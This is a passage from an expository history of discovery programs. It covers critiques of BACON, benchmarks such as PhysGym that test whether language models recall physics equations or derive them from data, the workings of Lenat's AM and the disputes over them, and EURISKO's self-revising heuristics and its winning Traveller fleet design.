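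The BACON team had partly anticipated the objection. They guessed that inducing laws from data might take up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time, and they regarded the choice of variables and instruments as further problems for other programs. Simon could also point out that most of the subjects he and Qin tested failed even with a perfectly prepared table, so preparing the data doesn't make the law obvious. And BACON.4 extended its own description when it introduced mass. These are reasonable answers to the charge that BACON did nothing, but they don't show that a program could choose the variables before anyone knows which law they will lead to, which was the more serious part of the objection.

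Heeffer also objects that many different laws fit the three imaginary planets. For example, *P* = (11*D*² + 85*D* − 36)/60 also gives periods of 1, 8 and 27. He suspects that BACON found Kepler's law instead of this one because its programmers had set up the rules to do so. He seems to be half right. BACON's rules for products and ratios could never have produced the quadratic, but there are also good reasons to prefer Kepler's law, though BACON didn't use them. The quadratic has three adjustable numbers, so it can be made to fit any three points, whereas Kepler's law fits all three with only one. One more planet would settle the question. In the real solar system, with distances and periods measured relative to the Earth's, the quadratic gives Mercury a slightly negative period.

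### Slezak, Collins and the sociology of science

In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued that BACON showed the "strong programme" in sociology to be empirically false. Its proponents held that social causes explain the content of scientific beliefs, including true ones. Slezak replied that BACON had no class interests, colleagues or career, yet reached the same laws as Kepler and Boyle. If a program can derive a law from data alone, he reasoned, social causes can't be necessary for it.

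Harry Collins, whose study of laser builders had made him a leading figure in the field, replied that the people around the machine had done the social part of the work. Their scientific community had taught them which quantities matter, which irregularities to ignore as error and what a law looks like. They used this training to prepare BACON's data and to recognise its output as a discovery. On this view, BACON did only the arithmetic to which people had reduced the problem.

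Collins's reply is a version of the representation objection that replaces perception with society, and BACON's prepared tables support it. Slezak has a case against anyone who thinks every inference needs a social cause, because BACON performs at least one kind of inference without one. However, few of the steps that led to Kepler's law were of that kind. Simon and colleagues had themselves named the social character of science as the first difference between discovery and other problem solving. The weakness in Collins's position is that he could give the same reply to any machine, whatever it achieved, because every program has builders. To make his claim testable, he would have to say which preparations count. He would find it hard to explain away a program that picked its own variables from raw records and found a law its builders didn't know, but BACON did neither.

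### Testing BACON on real measurements

In *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*, Schaffer (1990) complained that researchers had tested programs like BACON almost entirely on examples they had picked themselves. He gathered tables of real measurements, mostly from early twentieth-century issues of the *Physical Review*, for which a scientist had proposed a formula relating two variables. He fixed every detail of his programs before collecting 100 new cases to test them on.

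Schaffer's reconstruction of BACON depended heavily on its tolerance, which sets how much a term may vary and still count as constant. In an example from Miller and Banerjee, a term takes the values 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25, which have a mean of 1. The term is constant if the program allows deviations of 30 per cent, but not if it allows only 15. As Schaffer loosened the tolerance, the program went from finding the scientist's formula in less than 1 case in 100 to finding it in about 38 in 100. But it also produced nearly one wrong answer for every right one, and its user had to decide which to believe.

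Schaffer's analysis is also the best available removal test. He concluded that the rules for products and ratios, which the BACON team had emphasised, accounted for almost none of the successes, and that nearly all of them came from the part of the program that tested whether a formula fitted well enough. The team had said it held "no particular brief" for that part. Schaffer then wrote a program that does almost no searching. It considers a straight line and six simple powers, chooses between them with more careful statistics, and can report that it has found nothing. It matched the scientist in 31.5 of the 100 cases (Schaffer gave partial credit where a case had several tables).

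The search rules mattered little because scientists mostly proposed simple formulas, in as many as 70 per cent of the *Physical Review* cases Schaffer had collected before the test. But his program searches so little that it could never find Kepler's law. That law makes the period proportional to the distance raised to the power 1.5, which is not on Schaffer's list.

BACON's narrow range of formulas can be an advantage when data are scarce. Miller and Banerjee compared their version of BACON with PySR, a current program that searches a much larger range of formulas. On 27 noisy data points generated from the gas law, BACON's formula came about ten times closer to the true values than PySR's, which had fitted the noise as well as the law. PySR did better on larger and more complicated data. Miller and Banerjee counted BACON as successful if any one combination of its settings found the law.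 This helps BACON, whose results depend heavily on the tolerance setting.

BACON transferred to new problems far better than DENDRAL did. The same few rules recovered Kepler's law, Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric current. *BACON.5* (Langley, 1981) added the conservation of momentum and Joseph Black's law of specific heat. However, someone first had to turn each problem into a suitable table, so the transfer was partly the programmers' work. Schaffer's results also suggest that the rules were much less reliable on tables not prepared for them.

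BACON could produce new terms indefinitely, but not new kinds of term. To make it find hidden properties, common divisors or symmetries, the team had to add a rule for each. In 1977, Langley noted in *BACON* that the first version couldn't find laws that hold only under certain conditions and had to be told that time and objects were worth generalising over. Alai cites the philosopher Donald Gillies, who objected that the programs had found no new laws, whereas DENDRAL had solved problems that chemists actually had.

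People did a correspondingly large share of the work. Finding *D*³/*P*² among the 20 simple terms takes about 4.3 halvings. Suppose Kepler had considered only ten quantities for each planet, such as its brightness, distance and period. There are 45 ways to choose two of them, so picking the right pair takes about 5.5 halvings. People had made that choice before the program ran. The 5.5 halvings leave out the work of getting accurate values for the two quantities, which took Brahe and Kepler decades.

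### Language models and equations they may remember

BACON was given no physics, but a language model's training text contains Kepler's law many times, so the model may recall the law instead of finding it. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a test that varies how much a model's training text can help it. In each of its 97 physics problems, the model chooses values for some variables, gets the result, and must state the equation that connects them. The model may run up to 100 experiments and check one answer against the true equation.

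At the first level, the model gets a full description of the physical situation. The second level removes the description but still says what each variable means. The third removes those meanings as well, and the fourth replaces familiar symbols such as *m* with labels such as "var_1". The equation and the available experiments stay the same, so this is a removal test on the model's use of prior knowledge. These are the percentages of problems solved:

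| Model | Full description | Variables explained | Symbols only | No clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 49 | 36 | 31 |
| o4-mini | 63 | 41 | 32 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 21 | 22 | 12 |

All three models date from the first half of 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the differences between columns matter more than the scores. Each model solved roughly half as many problems without clues as with a full description. A model that knows enough physics could derive the equation from the full description without running any experiments, so the first column doesn't measure discovery from data. The last column is closer to what BACON and Qin and Simon's subjects did. The two better models still solved nearly a third of the problems in that column, but their successful attempts took two to three times as many experiments as with the full description. On problems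 with ten or more variables, they succeeded only with the full description.

When given the description, a model failed on some problems it had solved without clues. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply knowledge inconsistently, although some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same problem.

Recall is a particular worry in tests that use famous equations, because these appear in many textbooks. Chen and colleagues mention LLM-Feynman, a system built around a language model, which recovered over 90 per cent of a standard set of physics equations named after Richard Feynman. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SRBench (2025) to make recall less useful. They rearranged some known equations into unfamiliar forms and added invented terms to others. The best system they tried found the exact equation in about 32 per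 cent of cases. Even a correct answer on this benchmark only shows that a system can find a relation among quantities that somebody else has selected. The same is true of PhysGym at its hardest level, where the labels are meaningless but people who know the equation still choose the variables.

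## AM: a program that invented mathematical concepts

Lenat wrote AM at Stanford for his doctorate. The program started from 115 simple concepts, mostly to do with sets and lists, and was designed to define new concepts, collect examples of them and propose conjectures. Unlike BACON, whose critics complained that people had chosen the quantities before the program ran, AM was given no table to explain or problem to solve. Lenat (1976) reports in *AM* that it reached multiplication, prime numbers and the fundamental theorem of arithmetic (every whole number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes). AM could not prove anything and only checked its conjectures against examples.

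The theorem is ancient, but Lenat had given the program no information about numbers, and the results attracted a lot of attention. He and others then disagreed for about ten years about why AM had worked.

### Frames, rules and an agenda

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. There were 25 kinds of slot, including definitions, examples, generalizations, conjectures and the concept's worth. Most were empty at the start. The definitions were written in the programming language Lisp, so AM could run them. For example, it could test whether one set was the union of two others by running the definition of union on all three.

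Some of the starting concepts were kinds of object, such as sets and bags (unordered collections in which the same element can occur more than once). Others were operations for making new operations. Coalesce takes an operation with two inputs and uses the same input for both, which turns multiplication into squaring. Another runs an operation backwards.

About 250 heuristic rules filled in the slots. Each had a condition and a list of actions, and an action could add an entry to a slot, create a concept or propose a task. One rule proposed generalizing any concept with very few examples. If some, but not most, examples of one concept were also examples of a second, another rule defined a new concept for the overlap. Lenat attached each rule to a concept, and the rule also applied to every more specialized version of that concept, so a rule about predicates (tests that come out true or false)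 also worked for the equality of sets.

AM kept proposed tasks on a list, the agenda, together with the reasons for doing them, and always carried out the task with the highest rating. To rate a task, it squared the values of the reasons, added the squares, took the square root, divided by 1,000 and capped the result at 1. It then multiplied this by a weighted average of the worths of the type of action (20 per cent), the slot (30 per cent) and the concept (50 per cent).

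Lenat works this out for the task of checking the examples of primes. Four reasons support the task, with values of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. The worths are 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, with a weighted average of 630. The rating is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. The rating also determined how much computer time the task got, here about 41 seconds, before AM went on to another task.

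At a typical moment AM had around 4,000 empty slots to choose from, and Lenat thought that perhaps six would have been reasonable choices, so a random pick would have been reasonable about once in 670 attempts. AM's rules proposed the candidates themselves, so deleting a rule left less to search, unlike in DENDRAL, where the rules cut down what the generator produced and deleting one left more.

### From equality to prime numbers

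Two sets or lists picked at random are hardly ever equal. In Lenat's illustration, AM compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds two that are equal. This triggers the rule for predicates that are true less than about 5 per cent of the time. The rule proposes generalizing equality because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. The value of this reason is calculated as three times the ratio of failures to successes, which is 3 × 242/2, or 363.

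AM generalized equality by weakening its Lisp definition in several ways. One of the resulting predicates was true whenever two lists had the same length. A program can check this without counting by removing elements from both lists, one at a time, and seeing whether they run out together.

The next step used Canonize, one of AM's starting concepts. Canonize takes a strict test and a looser one, here equality and same length, and looks for a way to rewrite objects so that two of them pass the looser test exactly when their rewritten versions pass the strict one. AM replaced every element with the symbol T. The lists (A B C) and (X Y Z) have the same length, and both become (T T T), which preserves only the number of elements. Lenat called these collections of T's "numbers", and AM had defined them by its 44th task.

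Operations on collections now became arithmetic operations. Combining (T T) with (T T T) gives five T's, so union became addition. To multiply, AM took two bags, replaced every element of the first with a copy of the second and removed the inner brackets. With the same two bags, this gives two copies of (T T T), or six T's. AM later found multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. A rule then raised the worth of multiplication because the different definitions agreed.

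Another rule was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to the divisors of a number. At task 65 AM worked out 26 examples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6. It then applied a rule about extreme cases and looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and made a concept of each kind.

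AM at first gave the primes, which are the numbers with exactly two divisors, an interest rating of only 100. It raised the rating after studying the numbers with three divisors. AM took one of these, 49, looked up which other concepts it belonged to, and found odd numbers and perfect squares. The other ten examples were all squares too, though not all odd. AM then took the square roots and found that each had exactly two divisors. This is always true, because a number with exactly three divisors must be the square of a prime *p*, with divisors 1, *p* and *p*². Under AM's rules, this pattern was too regular to be a coincidence, so the program raised the rating of primes to 600.

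At task 79, AM examined the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM formed 13 conjectures from this one example, but only two held for all 26 numbers it had worked out. One of the two was that every number can be written as a product of primes. AM defined prime factorization as a new relation, and at the next task observed that it never gave more than one factorization for a number. Once AM had excluded the exceptions, 0 and 1, this was the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

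The same rules, applied to sums instead of products, led AM to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it since the eighteenth century. AM printed that the factorization conjecture might be very useful and that Goldbach's would be "cute but useless". This apparent mathematical taste came from a single rule. When AM derived primes from divisors, the rule attached a note to primes that conjectures relating them to multiplication or division would be natural and useful. Goldbach's conjecture is about addition, so the note didn't apply.

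### Who named the concepts and judged them

AM called the primes "Numbers-with-2-divisors", and a human user typed in the name "Primes". The user also named the factorization theorem and Goldbach's conjecture. AM could make up names, mostly by joining old ones, as in "TIMES-Itself" for squaring. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, says that AM and its successor often had to ask a human for more evocative names.

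In *Discovery Systems*, a paper on his attempt to rebuild AM, Haase (1987) argues that Lenat himself connected the lists of T's with the idea of number. The name "numbers" may lead a reader to assume that AM understood counting, when "lists of T's" would suggest only a trick with lists. AM treated names only as labels, and its arithmetic would have proceeded the same way if nobody had renamed anything.

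During a run, AM's rules rated how interesting concepts were, using formulas that Lenat had written by hand, one by one. People decided afterward which concepts to count as discoveries. Lenat also edited what readers saw, touching up the program's wording and cutting tasks he thought tangential, such as most of those between 67 and 79, though he said that about half of the omitted tasks were interesting in themselves. The task-by-task summary in the thesis comes from a run he describes as better than average.

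Users could also steer AM. In one run it defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way, found no pattern and was about to drop them. Lenat repeated the session with a user telling AM to keep going. AM then found that the odd numbers with this property are the ones that are two more than a prime. Two primes can add up to an odd number only if one of them is 2. AM made the observation only because a user thought the concept was worth more time.

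### How AM ran dry

Lenat reports that AM's performance got steadily worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and dropped it. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which stopped its progress in number theory. By task 106 it was printing a warning that no task on the agenda had an interest value above 200.

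Lenat later reported that AM's hit rate was 62.5 per cent over roughly the first 200 finds and then fell below 10 per cent. These percentages depend on what he counted as worthwhile, and his totals are inconsistent. In the thesis, AM grows from 115 concepts to about 300, which makes fewer than 200 new ones. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) gives about 300 new concepts, half of them well known. The abstract of Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* credits AM with hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. The fall in the hit rate is large enough that some loose counting would not explain it, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

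His first explanation was that AM had outgrown its heuristics. A mathematician who studies primes soon picks up rules of thumb about them, but AM could give a new concept only trivial rules, like the note about multiplication. It could not write better ones because the condition of a rule could be almost any piece of Lisp code, which AM could run but hardly analyse or modify.

When Lenat added heuristics to AM, its hit rate rose only slightly. He may have added the wrong ones, but the result suggests that AM was running out of something besides heuristics.

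### The dispute over AM's heuristics

In his thesis, Lenat claimed that good methods of proposing concepts and judging their interest are necessary and sufficient for doing mathematical research well. Three years later he described AM as a "living demonstration" that a few hundred general rules are enough to guide an automated mathematician. He had thought about the danger of rigging the rules to produce the right discoveries, and considered it unfair to include a rule that could help in only one situation. The rule about extreme cases passes this test, because it led to primes and also, when AM applied it to the intersections of sets, to pairs of sets with nothing in common.

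In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared different parts of Lenat's thesis and argued that the published rules and control structure could not account for the results. The thesis describes a simple loop in which AM takes the top task and runs the relevant rules. But some of the printed rules begin with a condition like "after trying to", which makes no sense unless the program keeps track of what other rules have done. At other important points, Lenat wrote only that the program used a hack. If AM's success depended heavily on code that readers couldn't see, it did not show that the listed heuristics were enough.

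In a reply he drafted in 1982, Lenat agreed that the thesis was sloppy in places and said that his critics had usually guessed correctly how the program worked. AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all again, and kept a detailed record of each task so that a rule could check whether the others had failed. The code contained about 150 rules rather than 243, because he had often printed one large block as several rules. He still insisted that the control structure was as he had described it and that the complexity was in the rules.

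He also said that a fundamental source of AM's power lay at a lower level, in its ability to write very small Lisp programs and test them on examples. AM began as a project on getting computers to write programs. His explanations settle many of the detailed questions, but they also support the main complaint, since the printed heuristics contain little about how AM wrote those programs.

Outsiders still had trouble working out what AM had done. Haase, who had rebuilt part of AM and talked to Lenat, thought the rule about overlapping concepts had produced the primes, but in the thesis they come from the rule about extreme cases. Other researchers couldn't check the code until it was recovered decades later.

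### Why small edits to a definition made sense

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown, a computer scientist at Xerox, offered an explanation based on representation. They say it became clearer while they were trying to discover new heuristics in the same way, which proved much harder. They still call AM's heuristics its source of power, but they give representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. Haase (1986) summarizes the argument in *Discovery Systems*. AM wrote its concepts in Lisp, a language with mathematical foundations, so small changes to the definition of a simple function tended to produce other simple and meaningful functions.

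The step from equality to length is a good example. Here is a simplified Lisp definition of when two lists are the same:

```lisp
(defun same (x y)
  (if (or (atom x) (atom y))
      (eq x y)
      (and (same (first x) (first y))
           (same (rest x) (rest y)))))
```

An "atom" is anything that can't be taken apart, such as a single symbol or the empty list. If *x* or *y* is an atom, the definition checks whether they are identical. Otherwise it applies itself again to check that the first elements are the same, and does likewise for the rest of the lists.

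If we delete the part that compares the first elements, the definition goes down both lists without comparing their elements and comes out true if they end together, so it now means "has the same length". If we instead delete the part that compares the rest of the lists, it means "starts with the same element". Both are sensible concepts, each one deletion away from equality. Not every edit works so well. Changing "and" to "or" gives a test that simple lists pass if they have the same length *or* match in at least one position, and it is hard to think of a use for that.

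Small edits to AM's definitions often made sense, so it could search by making them, an approach that had failed for DENDRAL's molecules. Lenat (1983) admitted that AM had this property "fortuitously". He credited John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, with building in the language's ties to mathematics.

Like the program that makes even numbers by doubling, AM had some of its knowledge in its generator. That knowledge came from the language AM used to write its concepts, and would not appear in a list of AM's heuristics.

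Lenat and Brown also admitted that primitives they had thought trivial contained heuristic knowledge. Coalesce is probably an example. A program that has Coalesce and can multiply is one step away from squaring, and Lenat included Coalesce because he knew that such operations are useful to mathematicians.

Still, the heuristics deserve some of the credit alongside Lisp. Weakening equality produced several predicates, and nothing in Lisp favors "same length" over "starts with the same element". AM needed Canonize to turn "same length" into numbers, and a rule to identify numbers as worth pursuing.

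The explanation can also help explain AM's exhaustion. A definition of equality takes five lines, and most of its parts do something that a mathematician could describe. Definitions in number theory build on earlier ones and become more complicated, so an arbitrary edit is less likely to produce one that makes sense. This would explain why adding heuristics hardly helped. It is an inference, though, and Lenat's hit rates don't test it separately, because the definitions became more complicated at the same time as the old heuristics became less relevant.

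### Cyrano and HR

Kenneth Haase, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested these ideas by building his own program, Cyrano. An early version, which closely followed the design of Lenat's programs, duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. Haase concluded that Lenat and Brown were right about Lisp but had overlooked how close AM's starting concepts were to some of its discoveries. By his count, multiplication was one step away and the divisors of a number were five steps away, so an exhaustive search would have found both eventually.

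Searching through edits could still take a long time. If AM had 20 possible edits at each step, there would be 3.2 million sequences of five edits, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take about a year. AM ran for only a couple of hours. Haase thought that AM had avoided most of this search by defining intermediate concepts and using them as new starting points. Once it had numbers, it could define operations on numbers directly, without going back to sets each time. He therefore considered numbers, rather than multiplication, the important discovery.

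He argued that a discovery program can keep doing this only if it can use its new concepts as inputs to the process that made them. The rule about overlapping concepts meets this requirement because the overlap of two classes is another class, which the program can then compare with a third using the same rule.

Haase found that Canonize recognized only a handful of ways to alter a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or changing elements. The lists of T's that it produced had no further structure it could use. AM ran it successfully only once, to get from bags to numbers. This is awkward for Lenat, who had said that he would not include guidance that could help in only one situation. He described Canonize in general terms, but the code seems to have been much narrower, and the most important step in the run depended on it. Canonize is probably the best support for Ritchie and Hanna's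 suspicion that the published description made AM look more general than it was.

Cyrano replaces the lists of T's with classes. It represents five as the class of all lists with five elements, and joining two lists automatically becomes addition. Since the classes are proper concepts, the program could in principle group them again, for example by putting together all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by seven. Haase expected Cyrano to do this, but in 1987 he wrote that the results were still to come. The version that had matched half of AM's performance was close to a copy of the old design, so its success is weak evidence for the new requirement. Haase's diagnosis of Canonize is convincing as an analysis of AM, but he had not yet shown that fixing the fault would let a program keep making discoveries.

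HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, is a better test. Simon Colton developed it at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s. Instead of AM's 250 heuristics, it had about ten general production rules, each of which turned one or two old concepts into a new one. To reach the primes, for example, HR could start with the relation between a number and its divisors. One rule counts the divisors, and another keeps the numbers that have exactly two. The result is again a concept with a definition and a table of examples, so any rule can use it as input, as Haase had required.

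HR also invented what Colton called refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. Twelve is refactorable because it has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Two mathematicians had already defined the concept in 1990, though Colton thought it was new. It has consequences that are not obvious from the definition, so it isn't an arbitrary combination. For example, an odd refactorable number must be a perfect square. All its divisors are odd, so the number of divisors must be odd too, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

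HR did all this without editing Lisp definitions, so Lisp is not necessary. It also did without most of what Lenat had put into his heuristics. Like AM, it used a representation in which a single step usually leads from one meaningful concept to another, which favours the more general form of Lenat and Brown's argument. But Colton gave HR some basic arithmetic to start with, so it did not have to repeat AM's step from sets to numbers. HR also used measures of interest to guide its search and passed its conjectures to a separate theorem prover, so production rules alone don't account for everything it did.

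### Lenat's experiments on AM

Lenat altered parts of AM to see what would happen. Changing the threshold for generalizing a predicate from 5 per cent to 1 or 25 per cent had almost no effect, and the precise formula for rating tasks was also unimportant. Removing a key concept such as equality did far more damage.

In another experiment, AM alternated between the best task on the agenda and a random one. Lenat reports that this slowed AM down by only a factor of two, though it no longer looked like a rational researcher. The result implies that the ranking mattered a lot. Half of the tasks were random and AM took twice as long, so the random tasks must have contributed almost nothing.

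None of these experiments separates the effect of the heuristics from the effect of the representation. To separate them, Lenat would have had to keep the heuristics and rewrite the concepts in a language where small edits usually produce nonsense.

He did try a transfer test by adding about two dozen concepts from plane geometry. Lenat says that AM was almost as productive there as before. It loosened the strict definitions of equality for lines, angles and triangles, and so arrived at parallel lines, equal angles, and similar and congruent triangles. This was the move that had led from equality to length, which is good evidence that the rule behind it was general. AM also found a geometric version of Goldbach's conjecture, that two angles with a prime number of degrees can add up to any angle between 0 and 180 degrees, give or take one degree. (It counted 0 and 1 among the primes here.)

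However, AM could not draw diagrams, and Lenat says in the 1979 article that this doomed it to propose many implausible conjectures about geometry. Somebody also had to write the new concepts in Lisp before AM could begin. AM transferred better than DENDRAL's planning rules, which failed on the next family of molecules, but only to a neighbouring part of mathematics.

### What Lenat had put in

Narrowing 4,000 possible tasks to about six reasonable ones takes about 9.4 halvings, and AM's rules had to do this again for each new task, without a person making the choices. In that respect, AM did more of the selection itself than BACON, which received the right two columns of numbers at the start.

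But Lenat wrote the rules, and he describes how somebody could collect them by working backwards from known discoveries. To explain the primes, he supposes a rule about extreme cases, which reduces the problem to explaining divisors. A rule about inverses reduces that to explaining multiplication, and so on until only simple ideas such as equality and union remain. AM then ran rules of this kind forwards from those ideas. It is less surprising that AM got from sets to primes, since a chain of rules was already known to connect them. Lenat also chose the starting concepts partly because he expected them to be enough to rediscover much of known mathematics.

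The result still has value, because the same rules also produced concepts that Lenat hadn't planned. The rule about extreme cases led AM to consider numbers with very many divisors as well as those with very few. An example is 12, which has more divisors than any smaller number. Ramanujan had studied these numbers in 1915, but Lenat had not come across them before AM proposed them. He wrote an appendix on their mathematics and regarded them as the main discovery that AM had inspired.

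## EURISKO: a program that revised its own heuristics

In 1976, the year he finished his thesis on AM, Lenat began work on a successor that would look for new heuristics as well as new concepts. He called it EURISKO, Greek for "I discover". Unlike AM's rules, each heuristic in EURISKO was a concept with its own frame, so other heuristics could generalize it, specialize it or rate its worth. Lenat assumed that rules that were good at inventing mathematical concepts would also be good at inventing rules. Getting this to work took him most of the next six years.

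### Why edits ruined heuristics

At first, each heuristic's code was in two slots, an IF part that determined when it applied and a THEN part that listed its actions. Each slot held one block of Lisp, typically about 60 lines long and sometimes more than a page. EURISKO edited these blocks as AM had edited its definitions, for example by removing a condition or swapping one function for another. Such edits had often worked on AM's short mathematical definitions, but Lenat reports that when applied to heuristics they produced rules that were almost always useless and often worse than useless.

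The length of the blocks explains much of this. Lines of a program depend on each other, so changing one can break others. Suppose, for illustration, that each other line in a block has a 5 per cent chance of depending on the line that changes. An edit then has about a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of leaving the rest of a 60-line block intact, compared with about 90 per cent (0.95²) for a three-line block. Lenat gives a similar explanation when he describes large programs as thousands of pieces in a kind of unstable equilibrium.

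Lenat's solution was to write heuristics in a new language built on RLL (Representation Language Language), which he had developed with Russell Greiner and Greg Harris. He searched the old blocks for code that many rules shared. Many rules, for example, printed a message just before they finished, so he moved the printing commands into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint and left out the details they had in common. He repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no IF or THEN slots remained. By 1982, he reported in his paper on the nature of heuristics, more than a hundred attributes of a heuristic had proved useful, including its origin and average running time.

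The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old edits began to produce a high percentage of good rules. A slot's name also indicated what it contained. Each entry in ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, was a series of commands for creating concepts, written in a known format, that should take about ten seconds per concept. EURISKO could therefore swap one such command for another and usually get something that made sense.

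EURISKO could also add slots, because each kind of slot had its own frame. When it designed microchips, the Parts slot filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device. One heuristic was to split any slot with three times the average number of entries, so EURISKO replaced Parts with narrower slots such as Gates and DopedRegions. According to Lenat, the program defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

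### The revision of H12

The 1983 paper follows one heuristic, H12, through a revision that failed. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. A third noticed that H12's slot IfPotentiallyRelevant joined its tests with AND. This slot held a quick check that EURISKO ran before the slower and stricter IfTrulyRelevant. EURISKO changed the AND to OR. With invented names for the tests, the change looks like this:

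```
H12    IfPotentiallyRelevant:   (AND test-1 test-2)
H12'   IfPotentiallyRelevant:   (OR  test-1 test-2)
```

The new version, H12', passed the quick check much more often, since it needed to satisfy only one test. But it passed the strict check no more often than H12, and the quick check took about as long as before, so the change gained nothing. In a 1980 draft, Lenat listed seven ways a heuristic can be bad, and H12' comes close to one of them, which is to look relevant but have conditions that never hold.

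EURISKO deleted H12' and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot, another was never to generalize the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. EURISKO had information that most such rules would be too extreme, so it followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

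The separate slots probably limited the damage here. H12' was still a working heuristic, and the strict check stopped it from acting in the wrong situations. In the old language, the same edit inside a single IF block might have removed that protection. The separate slots also made the lesson easy to record, because EURISKO could refer to the exact slot where the change had gone wrong.

A more successful revision made a general rule narrower. EURISKO had a heuristic that recommended replacing a function with one that could often do the same job using fewer resources. In Lisp, EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts separate copies with the same contents. After comparing examples, EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then produced the rule that programmers should use EQ instead of EQUAL when they can, to save time.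 This is good advice, though Lisp programmers already knew it.

### Designing a fleet for Traveller

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets then fight. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices, including its armour, engines, fuel and weapons. With ten options for each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ones. Lenat thought tactics hardly mattered once a battle had begun, so a program that could design a good fleet had a real chance of winning.

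Lenat described the game's rules to EURISKO by adding 146 concepts by hand, ranging from Game and Weapon to MesonGun and ComputerRadiationDamage. He also wrote three heuristics for running simulated battles, one for detecting when a battle was over, one for projecting the likely winner and one for detecting a stalemate. He supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast, with moderate armour and one huge gun. The makers of the game had concluded from a computer model that roughly this kind of fleet was best.

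EURISKO then changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for the difference that decided the outcome. It wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed further fleets that followed one of the rules and broke the others, and simulated battles with these too. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, and tried a very different design.

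The first changes were random. EURISKO soon found, for example, that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour were better, and it used such patterns to choose later changes. Lenat says this method of drawing rules from battles was not new, and attributes its apparent power to a representation well suited to rules about ship design.

The program could also learn a sound rule for the wrong reason. Energy guns started with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 as ships carrying them kept losing. The guns' main problem was that enough armour made a ship immune to them. But they also can't hit anything at long range, and from this EURISKO inferred that short-range weapons probably aren't worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice anyway.

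Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that EURISKO ran some 10,000 simulated battles before the tournament, each lasting between two and thirty minutes. This is barely possible. Lenat created the frame for energy guns on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. One computer running twelve hours a night for that month would have had about 360 hours, and 10,000 battles take 333 hours even at two minutes each. Lenat sometimes used more than one machine, which makes the figure more plausible. His own total of 1,300 hours of computing also includes the work for the 1982 tournament.

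### Ninety-six ships

The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 were of one slow, heavily armoured type that carried many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 fast, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO had also found a general rule that the best choice was usually near an extreme but not at it. For example, its ships were nearly as slow as the rules permitted, and the fleet was just under the limit of 100 ships.

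EURISKO usually lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five, but its losses were about 16 per cent of its fleet and the opponent's were 25 per cent. EURISKO had 70 ships left against 11 after the second exchange, and 46 against one after the fourth. Many small ships therefore beat a few powerful ones, although each powerful ship did far more damage.

The fleet also contained a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile ship. EURISKO had found its value by accident, when the only survivor on one side of a simulated battle was a lifeboat that the other side could not hit. EURISKO also designed a ship to destroy lifeboats in case an opponent had the same idea, although no opponent brought a lifeboat. This ship had a very large guidance computer and a single accelerator, a weapon that is easy to aim but useless against heavy armour.

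Lenat's fleet never used these special ships in battle. Before the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO started losing, he could leave only the agile ship in front, withdraw and repair the rest, and begin again as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

Lenat described the program's discoveries as unrealistic loopholes rather than principles of naval design. In the game, a hit on the crew reduces its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 falls to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough.

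Lenat thought the program benefited from its lack of common sense. Most players adapted rules that hold in real warfare, while EURISKO had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. The background knowledge that helps experts interpret unfamiliar situations would have been a handicap here, because the game's rules differed from reality in ways few players had explored.

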